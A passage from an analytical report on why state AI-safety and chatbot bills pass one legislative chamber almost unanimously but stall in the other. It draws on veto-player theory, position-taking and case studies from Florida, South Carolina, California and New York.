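One objection is that a speaker who can be removed is not really a veto player. A speaker needs the support of other members to keep the job. The political scientists Fouirnaies and Hall note that in every US legislature, the majority party's members hand some of their authority to a leader. If almost every member preferred the bill at 0.6, they could threaten to replace the speaker or take back some of that authority.

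This is a serious objection, but members who removed a speaker over one AI bill would risk their committee posts, their own bills and their party's unity. Easier methods, such as forcing the bill out of committee, are not always available. Jackman finds that gatekeeping is weaker where members can force bills out of committee, which suggests that gatekeepers' power depends partly on how hard they are to overrule.

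How much members care also matters. In the example, a member with an ideal point of 0.5 is 0.4 closer to the bill than to no regulation, while a member at 0.31 is only 0.02 closer. Both vote yes, so a roll call doesn't show the difference. If most members are like the second, a speaker can block a unanimously popular bill without much risk. The theory leaves this out because it includes only which of two policies a person prefers, not how strongly.

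Alternatively, the members may want the speaker to block the bill because they dislike it but prefer not to vote against it. The speaker would then be acting for a majority of members, who would be the true veto player. From the outside, this looks the same as a speaker defying his members, because in both cases the bill passes one chamber easily and never comes up in the other.

### What roll rates leave out

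Most of the evidence about agenda control uses roll rates, but roll rates could be low even if leaders had no special power. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel has argued that legislators' own preferences explain much of what looks like party influence. If one party holds 52 of a chamber's 100 seats, the other party needs three defectors to pass a bill against the majority's wishes. If the majority holds 70 seats, the other party needs 21. Large majorities would therefore lose less often even if their leaders never blocked a bill, and Shor and Kistner did find that larger majorities were rolled less.

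The Colorado and California cases are better evidence against Krehbiel's view, because the power to block bills varied while the legislators stayed much the same. Crosson's results are also useful evidence against it, because he measured policy change directly. But none of these studies covered bills that almost everyone supported.

A roll happens when a bill passes against the wishes of most of the majority party. The theory behind counting rolls is that leaders block bills that would divide or defeat their party. An AI bill that passes one chamber unanimously would not normally do either, so a speaker from the same party who blocks it in the other chamber may be stopping a bill that their own members want. The research shows that leaders can block bills and sometimes do, but not how often they do so against their own party's wishes.

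Roll rates also miss the most common way for a bill to fail, which is never coming up for a vote. Shor and Kistner found that, of the measures that did reach the floor, Democratic majorities supported and passed about 95 percent and Republican majorities 92 percent. Leaders may have kept unwelcome bills off the floor, or sponsors may have pushed only for votes they expected to win.

### Whether the theory predicts stalls

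The claim that a bill died because someone with the power to block it preferred the status quo can't be tested when the only evidence of that preference is the bill's death. To predict a stall, a researcher would need to know the preferences of the speaker and committee chairs before they acted.

Tsebelis says his theory can predict an outcome quite well if the researcher knows the veto players' preferences, the status quo and who makes the proposals. That information is often missing, so he usually predicts only whether large changes are possible. He describes his conditions as sufficient but not necessary to prevent large changes. Many veto players whose preferences are far apart will prevent such changes, but a few with similar preferences may or may not make them. The theory therefore allows for a legislature that could easily pass a bill but doesn't.

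Tsebelis also leaves out trades across issues. A speaker might accept an AI bill he dislikes in return for help with a tax bill, or block one he likes to put pressure on the other chamber, much as Massachusetts's senate president did with the horse-racing bill that Brown and Garlick describe. Tsebelis says that allowing such deals would make almost any outcome possible and systematic analysis impossible. Leaving them out is reasonable for a general theory, but they are common at the end of a session, when many bills stall.

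The theory can still be tested. Researchers could record what each speaker and chair had said about AI regulation, and how each had voted, before the first chamber passed its bill. If bills that a gatekeeper opposed were about as likely as other bills to become law without being narrowed, and deals on other issues didn't explain it, that would be strong evidence against the theory. It would mean that gatekeepers either had no real power to block bills or chose not to use it.

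Another test would compare Colorado and North Dakota, where gatekeepers can't kill a bill by ignoring it, with states where they can. If bills that passed one chamber almost unanimously failed in the second just as often in Colorado and North Dakota as elsewhere, gatekeepers would probably not be the main reason such bills fail. Researchers could also check whether narrowed bills pass more often, but they would need to account for sponsors being more likely to narrow a bill that is already in trouble.

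Tsebelis's theory implies that chambers with more distant preferences should find it harder to agree, but the evidence is mixed. Binder studied Congress from 1947 to 1996, using newspaper editorials to identify the important issues of each period and measuring how many of them Congress dealt with. She argues that differences between the House and Senate partly explain gridlock. In the states, Brown and Garlick found that the distance between the two chambers' middle members made little difference. Their result doesn't refute the theory, because the relevant veto player may be a speaker or chair whose views differ from the middle member's. But it does suggest that the average views of each chamber are a poor guide to which bills will stall.

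Oklahoma's two failed chatbot bills, one from each chamber, are harder to explain. If members voted for what they wanted and disagreed only about how strict to be, both chambers preferred some regulation to none, so a weak enough bill should have satisfied both. The theory can explain the failure if a gatekeeper or the governor wanted no regulation, or if the chambers disagreed about something other than strictness. The legislators may also have run out of time, or some may have voted for a bill they didn't especially want to become law.

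## Why legislators vote for bills they do not expect to become law

A roll-call vote is a public statement as well as a decision, and voters can reward a legislator for the statement even if the bill fails. In *Congress* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew assumed that members of the US Congress want to be reelected and asked which of their daily activities help.

### Taking positions and claiming credit

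One of those activities is *advertising*, which means getting one's name known without saying much about issues. Another is *credit claiming*, which means persuading people that one personally got the government to do something they wanted, such as building a dam. The last is *position-taking*, which means publicly stating a judgment on something people care about, whether in a speech, a press release or a roll-call vote.

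Legislators need a result to claim credit, but they can benefit from taking a position without one because voters reward the statement itself. In Mayhew's words, the position taker is "a speaker rather than a doer." *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena* (Highton and Rocca 2005) quotes his later remark that politicians "often get rewarded for taking positions rather than achieving effects."

Mayhew thought ordinary members could claim little credit for major laws, because Congress has 535 members and few voters can check who did what. One House member told an interviewer that audiences at home didn't care that he had sponsored an act, so he began telling them that he supported it. State legislators face the same difficulty with an AI safety law. The sponsor may be able to claim credit for it, but a senator who only voted for the bill gets most of the available political reward on the day of the vote.

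Committee work is an exception. Mayhew observed that members can believably claim credit for blocking a bill in subcommittee, because the few people watching include interest groups that know what happened. In the 1960s, postal unions followed the post office committees closely and gave money and volunteers to members who helped them on salary bills. A legislature can therefore please both the public and an industry that opposes a bill if members vote yes and a committee chair in the other chamber holds it.

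Sometimes legislators take a position only because refusing would be awkward. In early 1973, 76 US senators signed on to a provision to deny trade concessions to the Soviet Union until it let Jews emigrate without heavy fees. One senator explained that signing offended nobody, while not signing might offend some Jewish voters.

A second chamber also gives members someone else to blame. The Council on Foreign Relations' 2011 post *Congressional Constants* uses the name "Mayhew's Law" for the idea that lawmakers need to be on the right side of an issue but do not need to be on the winning side. Its example is the House Republicans' planned vote to repeal the Affordable Care Act while Democrats controlled the Senate. The repeal would fail there, and voters who wanted it would blame the Democrats. Blame is harder to shift in a state where one party controls both chambers, though voters who never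 hear that a bill died will not blame anyone for it.

Mayhew admitted that the electoral effect of taking positions was hard to measure. He cited an estimate that an unusually liberal House Republican would win at least 6 percent more of the two-party vote than a very conservative one in the same district. That estimate is for a whole voting record. He wrote that most single votes draw little reaction at home, so the reward for one vote on an AI bill is probably small.

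### Why a yes vote on AI is attractive

Even a small reward can decide a legislator's vote when voting yes has no downside, and AI regulation is popular. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) collects recent polling. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, nine in ten Americans supported guardrails for AI, and 86 percent favored requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In a 2025 survey by Fathom, an organization that promotes independent checks on AI systems, 56 percent said they would trust independent experts to develop the guardrails.

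The Quinnipiac question about standards is more informative because it mentioned a drawback, but neither poll measures how much people care. Someone who favors guardrails may never choose a candidate because of them, or notice whether a particular bill became law. Broad support combined with low attention would suit position-taking. A vote against AI safety would be easy to attack in a campaign, while few voters would punish a member for a bill that passed a vote but never became law.

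The poll questions were also about principles. A legislator can satisfy someone who wants "guardrails" by voting for almost any AI bill, regardless of its penalties or which companies it covers. The companies read the details and may object to provisions the polls did not cover.

### What a yes vote costs

Suppose a state senator privately opposes an AI bill because a large employer in her district dislikes it. Voting yes gains her 1 unit of goodwill from voters, but if the bill becomes law, she loses 5 units because the employer will hold her vote against her. Voting no leaves her goodwill unchanged. Her expected gain from voting yes is 1 − 5*p*, where *p* is the chance that the bill becomes law once her chamber passes it, so she does better by voting yes only when *p* is below 0.2.

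A sincere supporter also gains 1 from the vote and another 5 if the bill becomes law. The expected gain is 1 + 5*p, which is positive whatever the chance of enactment, p.

| Chance the bill becomes law | Private opponent's expected gain from yes | Sincere supporter's expected gain from yes | Votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Both yes |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2 | Opponent indifferent, supporter yes |
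| 0.4 | −1 | 3 | Opponent no, supporter yes |
| 0.9 | −3.5 | 5.5 | Opponent no, supporter yes |

In a chamber with 30 supporters and 15 private opponents like this senator, the bill passes 45–0 if its chance of enactment is 0.1 and 30–15 if the chance is 0.4. A 45–0 vote is good evidence that few members strongly opposed a bill if they expected it to become law, but it is no evidence of how many wanted the bill if they thought it was doomed.

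The cutoff of 0.2 is the gain divided by the loss. If AI regulation became popular enough to double the gain from a yes vote, the cutoff would rise to 0.4. A member who would lose less than 1 from enactment votes yes even if the bill is certain to become law.

Brown and Garlick found that second chambers pass about 73 percent of the bills that reach them. At those odds, the senator would expect to lose about 2.7 by voting yes, so she would vote no. Only members whose loss from enactment is less than about 1.4 times their gain from the vote would vote yes. A strong opponent would need some reason to think that this bill is less likely than most to pass the second chamber, such as a promise from that chamber's speaker to hold it. Position-taking therefore explains a unanimous vote better when members could foresee the obstacle.

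The example assumes that the employer punishes her for her vote. If she instead objects to the law itself, a yes vote hurts her only if it decides the outcome, which it almost never will. If the chance of that is one in a hundred, her expected loss from voting yes is at most 0.05, and she still gains 1. She would therefore vote yes even on a bill that was sure to become law.

A committee chair who dislikes the bill is in a different position, because the chair's decision often settles the outcome. By holding the bill, the chair avoids the whole loss of 5, and no roll call records the decision. A legislator could rationally vote for an AI bill on the floor in March and, as a chair, hold the other chamber's version in committee in April.

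### Bills meant to fail

In Congress, party leaders sometimes spend floor time on bills that everyone knows will fail. The political scientist Jeremy Gelman (2017), in *Rewarding Dysfunction*, called a bill "dead on arrival" if it met three conditions. It had no chance of becoming law under the current officeholders, attaching it to another bill would not have saved it, and both policymakers and outside observers knew that it was doomed. He found 270 such bills that majority parties brought to the floor from 2003 through 2012. (His 2020 book on the subject counts 226 over the same years.)

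Many of the doomed bills were on subjects too obscure for most voters, such as farm dust, so Gelman examined who rewards legislators for supporting them. He looked at campaign advertisements and the scorecards interest groups use to rate legislators. Groups used doomed bills to support members of the majority party more often than opposing groups used them to attack those members. The political rewards were also larger than those from bills that could have become law. Gelman argues that doomed bills show groups which legislators are their allies and commit the party to the groups' preferred policy.

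This explains little about a unanimous vote, because a scorecard can't distinguish allies from opponents when everyone votes yes. Members probably support unanimous AI bills more to avoid giving offense, as the 76 senators did in 1973. Gelman also doesn't count opening offers in a negotiation as dead on arrival, so Hawaii's chatbot bill, with its placeholder date in the year 3000, doesn't qualify.

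His research does give sincere supporters a reason to vote for a bill they expect to fail. In a 2020 Good Authority article, *House Democrats are sending dead on arrival bills to the Senate*, he describes how parties use these votes to settle internal disagreements and put members on record, so they can move quickly when they win control. Democrats passed the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act, on pay discrimination, as a doomed bill under President George W. Bush, and it became one of the first laws President Barack Obama signed.

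Most doomed bills don't become law in later years either. Gelman predicted that a 2020 House vote on the Justice in Policing Act, a police reform bill, would greatly improve the bill's chances of becoming law if Democrats won that year's elections. Democrats won, and the House passed the bill again in 2021, but it stalled in the Senate. Still, a member can vote for a policy they want without expecting it to become law that year. State legislators who pass an AI bill for the second or third time may be doing the same.

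### New York's one-house bills

New Yorkers call a bill that passes only one chamber a *one-house bill*. According to *Tale of the Tape* (2026), by the nonprofit New York Public Interest Research Group, the Senate passed 1,621 bills in the 2026 session and the Assembly passed 950, including 759 that passed both. That left 862 bills that passed only the Senate and 191 that passed only the Assembly. These one-house bills made up 58 percent of the bills that passed either chamber, so New York's concurrence rate was about 42 percent, far below the 73 percent average.

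Party control explains part of the pattern. In 2018, the last year before Democrats took control of both chambers, 68 percent of the bills that passed at least one chamber passed only one. The share fell to 46 percent in 2019. By 2026 just over half of that drop had reversed, although Democrats had held both chambers throughout. NYPIRG says the reason for the Assembly's lower output is unclear and sees no obvious pattern in which bills pass.

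Fewer than half of the bills that pass the New York Senate also pass the Assembly, so senators have good reason to give less weight to what would happen if a bill became law. That chance, 0.47, is still too high for a senator with the gain and loss in the earlier example to vote yes. But senators whose loss is up to about twice their gain would vote yes, compared with 1.4 times at the national average. Position-taking should therefore be easier in New York than in most states.

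The Senate recorded 724 bill passages in June 2026, about 44 percent of its total for the year, although the month had only four scheduled session days. A bill that leaves the Senate in those days gives the Assembly almost no time to act, and a sponsor who badly wanted a law would have pushed for an earlier vote. But leaders control the calendar, so a late vote is better evidence of their priorities than of the sponsor's.

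These figures can't show how many one-house bills were passed as position-taking, because they don't include vote margins and may count two chambers' rival versions of one policy as two one-house bills.

### Most floor votes are lopsided

A unanimous vote on an AI bill is less remarkable than it sounds. The Virginia Public Access Project's *Party-Line Voting at 2026 Crossover* (2026) found that most floor votes in the first half of Virginia's 2026 session were unanimous, even though contested votes had become more common. Of nearly 2,400 bills introduced that session, 376 passed unanimously, according to RVA Mag's *Where Virginia Democrats and Republicans Actually Agreed This Session* (2026). In Utah, the average successful bill in 2018 had the support of more than nine in ten legislators, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Legislative surprises* (2018). In Congress, by contrast, Roll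 Call's *Vote studies* (2026) found that 2025 was the most partisan year for floor votes since the study began.

Legislators cast many of these votes because they agree with the bill. Richard Meagher, a political scientist at Randolph-Macon College, told RVA Mag that most of the bills with broad support in Virginia were on less controversial subjects. Some AI provisions are also less controversial. Few legislators would object to making a chatbot tell users that it is not human, or to requiring a plan for responding to users who mention suicide.

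Gatekeepers also remove disputed bills before they reach a floor vote. The political scientist Colin Moore told Civil Beat (2025) that Hawaii's legislators vote yes so often because bills that cause disagreement are "killed ahead of time." He thought the same was true of most states where one party dominates. Under those conditions, a unanimous vote in the first chamber shows that nobody powerful there objected strongly, but not whether the speaker or committee chairs in the second chamber object.

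Legislators may also vote yes out of deference to a trusted colleague who sponsored the bill or a committee that approved it, since they don't have time to study everything. Adam Brown, of Brown and Garlick, found that Utah's legislators rarely vote bills down, according to the Salt Lake Tribune. He said they seem reluctant to vote against friends and rely on leaders to stop bad bills by preventing final votes in the rushed last days. If so, a yes vote may mean only that the sponsor is well liked.

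Some chambers have counted members as voting yes by default. In New York around 2000, a member who had signed in for the day usually counted as a yes vote unless they signaled a no, even if they had left the room. From 1997 to 2001, the state's Senate voted on 7,109 bills and defeated none.

Deference and position-taking both lead to yes votes, but a member who defers has no firm view of the bill, while a position taker votes for it despite opposing it. A sponsor may be able to win over colleagues who never read the bill, but will find it much harder to persuade those who read it and hope it dies.

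### When legislators reject what they would otherwise support

Legislators also vote no on proposals they might like. In *Partisan Obstruction in Antimajoritarian Institutions*, Broockman and Butler ran survey experiments in which sitting elected officials had to judge policies quickly. The experiments varied which party had supposedly proposed each policy. Officials opposed a policy significantly more when they thought the other party had proposed it.

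Broockman and Butler give two reasons for this. On prominent issues, blocking a popular proposal denies the other party credit for it. On minor ones, legislators can judge a bill by the party that proposed it instead of reading it, because in a polarized legislature they would probably reach the same view anyway. In Broockman and Butler's other experiments, officials saw an advantage for their party in denying credit to their opponents.

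These were survey answers about proposals, not votes on real bills, but they help explain both why AI bills win broad support and why they stall. A legislator who votes by checking who is behind a bill will usually vote yes if members of both parties support it. Near-unanimous votes on AI bills suggest that the subject had not yet become a party issue in those chambers. A wish to deny the other party credit could explain a stall where different parties control the two chambers, since the second can quietly hold a popular bill from the first. It can't explain a stall where one party controls both, as Republicans did in South Carolina when S. 788 stalled, unless the two chambers compete for credit.

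Pressure from their own party leaders also influences legislators. For *Legislative Institutions as a Source of Party Leaders' Influence* (2016), Anderson, Butler and Harbridge surveyed 342 state legislators in June 2014 about their state's gas tax. Each gave four figures in cents per gallon: what their voters wanted, what their party leaders wanted, what they personally wanted, and what they would choose as a legislator after weighing everything. Because all four figures were on the same scale, the researchers could estimate how much each of the first three influenced the fourth.

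Legislators' own views counted most. Leaders' views counted for more in chambers where the majority party controls the calendar than in other chambers. One minority-party legislator wrote that majority members who vote against their leaders can lose a chairmanship, campaign support or their own bills. The same legislator saw little point in punishing minority members, because "the majority only runs bills that will pass with their votes."

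The survey is some evidence that lopsided votes are not always a pretense. About 60 of the legislators, in New Hampshire and Wyoming, had recently voted on a proposal to raise the gas tax, and their stated positions predicted their votes even after the researchers accounted for party. But the respondents were a small share of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, and the gas tax is a familiar issue. Many legislators probably have weaker views on frontier AI models, which would make them easier for sponsors and leaders to influence.

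### Evidence that could separate support from position-taking

Voting yes takes little effort or political risk, so more demanding actions would be better evidence that a legislator wants a bill to become law. Mayhew describes an example from 1937, when the House Rules Committee was holding back the first federal minimum wage bill and supporters circulated a petition to force it to the floor. After two candidates who had campaigned for the bill won Senate primaries in Florida and Alabama, House members rushed to sign. The petition soon had the 218 signatures it needed, and the bill later passed. Those members had elections in mind too, but signing meant publicly overriding a powerful committee. The case also shows that position-taking can help a bill become law if voters reward members for forcing a vote as well as for casting one.

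Members of the first chamber can't sign a petition in the second, but they can still help the bill pass there. Sponsors who want a law can testify before the other chamber's committee, accept amendments that narrow the text, and recruit an ally there to file a companion bill early. Leaders can do more. They can bargain with bills the other chamber wants or write the policy into the budget, as South Carolina's senators did with their property tax cut. If a chamber passes an AI bill unanimously and its members then do none of this, the bill probably wasn't a high priority for them.

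Visible effort doesn't prove that a sponsor wants a bill to pass, either. Some sponsors publicly ask for a vote on their own bill while privately urging the committee not to hold one. Concessions are harder to fake, because a sponsor who satisfies a hostile chair by giving up a provision that supporters care about loses something whether or not the bill passes.

The most direct test of position-taking is how members vote on a bill the other chamber has already passed, because those who privately oppose it can no longer count on that chamber to stop it. If position-taking is common, a chamber that passed its own AI bill unanimously should often split over a similar bill from the other chamber, or avoid voting on it. Oklahoma's two failed chatbot bills fit this prediction, but their failure has other possible explanations.

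Some evidence points against this explanation. The Illinois House voted 110–0 for a frontier AI bill when its vote was decisive, and Hawaii's final votes on its chatbot law were unanimous in both chambers. A member who strongly opposed either bill and expected blame for a yes vote would have had good reason to vote no.

But those votes happened only because gatekeepers in both chambers allowed them, so they are a selected group. The bills that never came up in the second chamber may have had more hidden opponents, or only one. A fairer comparison would use states such as Colorado, where leaders can't keep a bill that has left committee off the calendar. If members there voted for their own chamber's AI bills and against similar bills from the other, position-taking would be the most likely explanation. If they voted for both, private opposition among ordinary members could not be a common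 reason AI bills stall, at least in Colorado.

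## How bills die in the second chamber

During the first week of March 2026, three chatbot bills that had each passed one chamber failed in the other. Utah's Senate voted down a House bill, HB 438, on the floor. A committee of Virginia's House of Delegates postponed a Senate bill until 2027. Florida's House speaker made clear that he would not bring up a Senate bill. A Troutman Pepper Locke newsletter covered all three.

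Bill deaths like those in Florida and Virginia are harder to explain than floor defeats because it can be unclear afterwards whether a leader declined to schedule the bill or the bill arrived too late.

### Florida's speaker and the AI Bill of Rights

Florida's SB 482, titled the "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights", would have required a parent's consent before a minor could open an account with a companion chatbot. Operators would have had to remind users regularly that they were not talking to a person. Tom Leek, a Republican state senator, filed it in December 2025. Republicans controlled both chambers, and the Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had pushed for the bill for months, so neither divided control nor fear of a veto can explain why it failed.

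The Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2025), the bill's official history, shows that the commerce committee approved the bill 10–0 and the appropriations committee approved it 18–0. On March 4, senators amended the bill and passed it 35–2. One amendment gave companies 45 days to fix most violations before facing fines of $50,000, according to Caputo's *DeSantis’ AI Bill of Rights clears Senate* (2026).

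The bill's prospects in the House were already poor. That same day, Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican from Miami, told reporters that the House would not take up bills that had not yet moved there. He was answering a question about another bill, but he also said that the House agreed with the White House that AI policy belonged to the federal government. The House received SB 482 on March 5 but never referred it to a committee. The bill "died in messages" on March 13, meaning it was still waiting for the House to act, and no House member had voted on it at any stage.

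### A second Senate vote with no prospect in the House

Leek said he hoped to revive the bill in a special session, according to WPTV's *Not dead yet* (2026). In April, DeSantis added vaccine exemptions and AI to the agenda of a session he had called to redraw the state's congressional districts. On the Friday before it opened, Senate President Ben Albritton told senators in a memo that they would pass the AI bill, the Miami Herald reported. Jason Brodeur, another Republican senator, filed it as SB 2D. He told colleagues it was "the same one we voted for last month" (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026).

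The session opened on April 28. That morning, Perez announced that the House would deal only with redistricting, according to WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis' AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026). The Senate still withdrew SB 2D from its only committee, gave it the remaining readings and passed it 37–1 that day. The House sent the bill to a subcommittee on information technology, where it died on April 29, according to the Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), with two days left in the special session.

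Senators treated the governor's vaccine proposal differently. They had passed a vaccine bill 23–15 in the regular session but chose not to advance it again after Perez's announcement, according to WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026). By then, neither the vaccine bill nor the chatbot bill could become law. A second vaccine vote would have publicly divided Senate Republicans without changing the outcome, while the chatbot vote let 37 senators go on record for protecting children. Position-taking explains the difference well, though Senate leaders may also have wanted a lopsided vote to put pressure on the speaker.

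The 37–1 tally is weak evidence of how many senators wanted the law, because by the afternoon of the vote the bill had almost no chance of becoming law. Erin Grall, a Republican, cast the only vote against it, but not because she wanted chatbots left alone. She argued that the bill weakened protections for parents while making them believe that legislators were protecting their children.

### Federal rules or a quarrel over the budget

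Perez said openly that he was stopping the bill, which most gatekeepers don't do. His reasons are harder to judge. The reason he repeated from March to April was that the federal government should regulate AI. He told reporters in March that if Florida acted alone, only some states' children would be safe.

In April he added that nobody had filed a bill on AI or vaccines before the special session (Mitchell, 2026, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*). He presumably meant House bills, since Brodeur had filed SB 2D four days earlier. This second explanation is weak, because House members had no reason to file a bill that their speaker had already refused to take up, and the House could have considered the Senate's bill.

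Other House leaders shared his view of federal regulation. Sam Garrison, the Republican in line to become speaker after the 2026 elections, said he hoped Congress would pass something. Fentrice Driskell, the Democratic leader, worried that separate state laws would create a patchwork. Anna Eskamani, another Democrat, favored consumer protections and doubted that Washington would provide them. Nobody appears to have tallied the positions of the other House members.

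Perez said that he also wanted to protect children, but he objected to the state doing it. A 45-day grace period does not meet that objection, and lower fines wouldn't either. The speaker in the earlier model, by contrast, disliked strict rules but would accept weak ones. Perez didn't oppose every state law connected with AI, though. In the regular session, the legislature required companies building very large data centers to pay for their own electricity and water, which states already regulate.

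Caputo instead said SB 482 had stalled because of tension between the House and Senate. Relations were so tense that, a week before the session was due to end, the two had made little progress on the budget, the only package they must pass each year. On this account, Perez may have been holding back the Senate's priorities to gain an advantage.

Perez also had a long-running feud with DeSantis, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis frustrated after state House speaker denies consideration* (2026). States Newsroom's *Florida’s AI Bill of Rights* describes the House under Perez as opposed to most of the governor's ideas. Both measures that Perez refused in April were DeSantis priorities.

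Some evidence supports Perez's own account. He made the same argument for two months, and Driskell, who had no part in the Republican quarrels, agreed with it. Trump administration officials had also contacted Perez about the bill. He was not reusing one excuse for everything the governor wanted, since on vaccines he argued that unvaccinated students could spread diseases such as measles. But a speaker who wanted to punish the Senate would also need a respectable reason, and he could cite the president's position on state AI laws. Both explanations can be true. A speaker who already disliked the bill had little to lose by blocking it during a budget fight, and he might have let it through if relations had been better.

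Florida's 2027 session will partly test the two explanations, because DeSantis's term will have ended and the House will have a new speaker, Garrison. If Garrison also refuses to take up a chatbot bill, the federal argument probably mattered more than the quarrels.

### South Carolina's April 10 deadline

The dates of South Carolina's S. 788, the bill on AI in therapy, largely explain why it died. No speaker announced that he was blocking it.

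| Date in 2026 | What happened to S. 788 |
|---|---|
| January 13 | The Senate referred it to the Labor, Commerce and Industry Committee |
| March 17 | A telehealth group asked the committee for changes |
| March 31 | The committee approved it with an amendment |
| April 10 | The House's deadline for receiving Senate bills passed |
| April 28 | The Senate adopted the amendment and voted 44–0 for the bill |
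| April 29 | The Senate gave it a third reading and sent it to the House |
| April 30 | The House referred it to its Medical, Military, Public and Municipal Affairs Committee |
| May 14 | The regular session was due to end |

Under the South Carolina Legislature's *Rule 5*, the House may not consider a Senate bill that it receives after April 10 unless two-thirds of the members present and voting agree to waive the rule. The member requesting the waiver gets three minutes to explain it, and no one else may debate it. If the House refuses, it cannot vote on a waiver for that bill again. The rule also requires the speaker to enforce the deadline, so a speaker who supported S. 788 could not have let it through alone.

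The House adopted a resolution on this deadline in 2017 by 103–0, according to LegiScan's *SC H3494* (2017). With the same number of members voting, a waiver for S. 788 would have needed 69 votes, and 35 members could have blocked it. The rule lets any group of more than a third of the voting members block a late bill, whereas an on-time bill needs only a majority to pass.

S. 788 reached the House almost three weeks late. It needed a waiver, a committee's approval and passage by the full House within about two weeks. LegiPlex lists only one step there, the referral on April 30, and the bill died when the two-year cycle ended.

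The deadline would have stopped the bill even if no House member had opposed it. Brown and Garlick's finding on session length doesn't rule out individual cases like this one. The delay happened in the Senate, where the committee kept the bill for 11 weeks and approved it ten days before the deadline, and the full Senate then waited another four weeks to vote. If senators had voted in the first week of April, the House would have received the bill on time.

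A crowded floor calendar, low priority, or a leader who preferred to send the bill over too late could each explain the delay. The bill's action history is the same in each case.

Senators were working on other AI bills after the deadline. On April 15, a Senate panel heard two chatbot bills that sponsors planned to combine and push through before the session ended, the Charleston City Paper reported. The panel's chair, Sean Bennett, urged business groups to submit their amendments quickly because the panel would act at its next meeting. Senators may have expected the House to waive its rule, or thought the bills worth passing even if they went no further. In 2024, a House member wrote in Nathan's News that bills that missed that year's crossover deadline basically couldn't become law that year without the two-thirds vote.

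The South Carolina Legislature's *Senate Roll Call Vote Number 793* (2026) records a unanimous vote, with 44 senators in favor and two excused absences. The vote came 18 days after the bill missed the House's deadline, so any senator with private doubts could have voted yes at little risk, though nothing shows that any had them.

### Who had asked for changes to S. 788

The telehealth group was ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, whose members include hospital systems, technology companies and drug manufacturers. It told the Senate committee in a letter that it broadly supported the bill's intent but wanted several changes first. It had opposed similar laws in Illinois and Nevada, which it believed had inspired S. 788.

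Some of the group's points were about drafting. The bill let therapists use AI for office tasks that "do not involve communication", but listed appointment reminders as an example. The group wanted the bill to rule out only therapeutic communication. It also argued that the definition of therapy was broad enough to cover health coaches and everyday emotional support. It thought the rule allowing AI to track clients' progress only with anonymous data made no sense, because tracking a client requires knowing which client the data describe.

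Other requests would have changed the policy. ATA Action wanted to remove the ban on using AI to detect clients' emotions, arguing that such tools can detect suicidal thoughts between sessions. It also wanted an exemption for products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. The group represents companies that make these products, so its members also had a commercial interest in the exemption.

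The committee approved an amended bill two weeks after the letter. The timing is consistent with a response to ATA Action, but LegiPlex's history doesn't record what the amendment changed. The letter asked the Senate committee for amendments, so it isn't evidence that anyone asked the House to hold the bill. ATA Action may have dropped its objections after the amendment or repeated them privately to House members.

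### California's suspense file

California's legislature stops many bills at once. Each chamber's Appropriations Committee reviews bills that would cost the state money. Bills that would cost more than $50,000 in the Senate, or $150,000 in the Assembly (the lower chamber), go to the *suspense file*, a list of bills that wait until the committee decides all of them at a single hearing. Almost any bill that gives a state agency new work can exceed those amounts.

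While a bill waits, staff analyze its cost and legislators negotiate over it. There is usually no public testimony, according to *Held in suspense*, an explainer from the AI advocacy group Transparency Coalition (TCAI). On August 13, 2026, the Senate committee dealt with 566 bills and the Assembly committee with 293, according to *Legislature’s Appropriations Committees hold critical suspense hearings* (2026), a review by the state's school boards association (CSBA). The committees held about a quarter of the bills, which were effectively dead because the session ended on August 31, according to the *Legislative Update* from the state association of counties (CSAC).

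A committee can hold a bill without explaining why. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) gives a vote count beside most of the bills the committee passed, such as 5–2 for AB 1405, on registering AI auditors. Beside AB 412, on copyrighted material in AI training data, it has only the words "Held in Committee and under submission". The public therefore can't see how many members wanted to stop a bill that was held.

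SB 468, by Senator Josh Becker, died this way in 2025. It would have required AI developers that process personal information to protect that information to the same standard as companies in other industries. On May 23, the Senate committee left the bill on the suspense file but released SB 243, on companion chatbots (*TCAI's AI Legislative Update (2025)*). SB 468 was still in its first chamber, so it did not stall in the strict sense, but its death shows that a costly bill has to get past two fiscal committees, one in each chamber.

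### A 37–0 bill on the Assembly's suspense file

SB 833, by California Senator Jerry McNerney, stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It would have required state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure, such as dams and water systems, to have a person monitor the AI and, in most cases, approve its actions in advance. The Senate passed it 37–0 on June 3, 2025, and the Assembly's privacy committee approved it 15–0 in July (LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025)). The Appropriations Committee postponed its decision that August until the next year, then held the bill on August 13, 2026. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) gives no reason for holding it.

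Cost is a plausible reason that bills die in the second chamber. *SB 833*, a California Assembly Appropriations Committee analysis for a hearing on August 20, 2025, estimated that the Department of Technology would need $1.8 million in the first year and the Office of Emergency Services $4.6 million, and that the total for all agencies might reach tens of millions of dollars a year. These sums are far above the $150,000 threshold.

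However, the committee often reduces a bill's cost instead of killing the bill. At the same hearing, it removed the loans and grants from a housing bill and reduced how often a parks bill required reports. It could have tried something similar with SB 833, for example by amending the bill to cover fewer agencies.

The same list shows that the committee released nine of McNerney's other bills, so a quarrel with him is unlikely to be why SB 833 stalled. Two of the nine concerned AI standards and automated decisions, so the committee was not blocking all AI regulation. Industry opposition is a possible explanation, but private companies had less to oppose by then. An earlier text of the bill, published in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), would have required any entity whose conduct could affect critical infrastructure to report AI failures to the state. The version that reached the Appropriations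 Committee covered only state agencies.

SB 833 may have had too few active supporters. A Senate committee analysis from April 2025 lists two organizations in favor, Oakland Privacy and the Transparency Coalition, and none against. Few groups would have complained if the committee held the bill, while the agencies would have had to find money if it passed. This is a guess based on who went on record, because the negotiations were private.

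### A unanimous vote on a different bill

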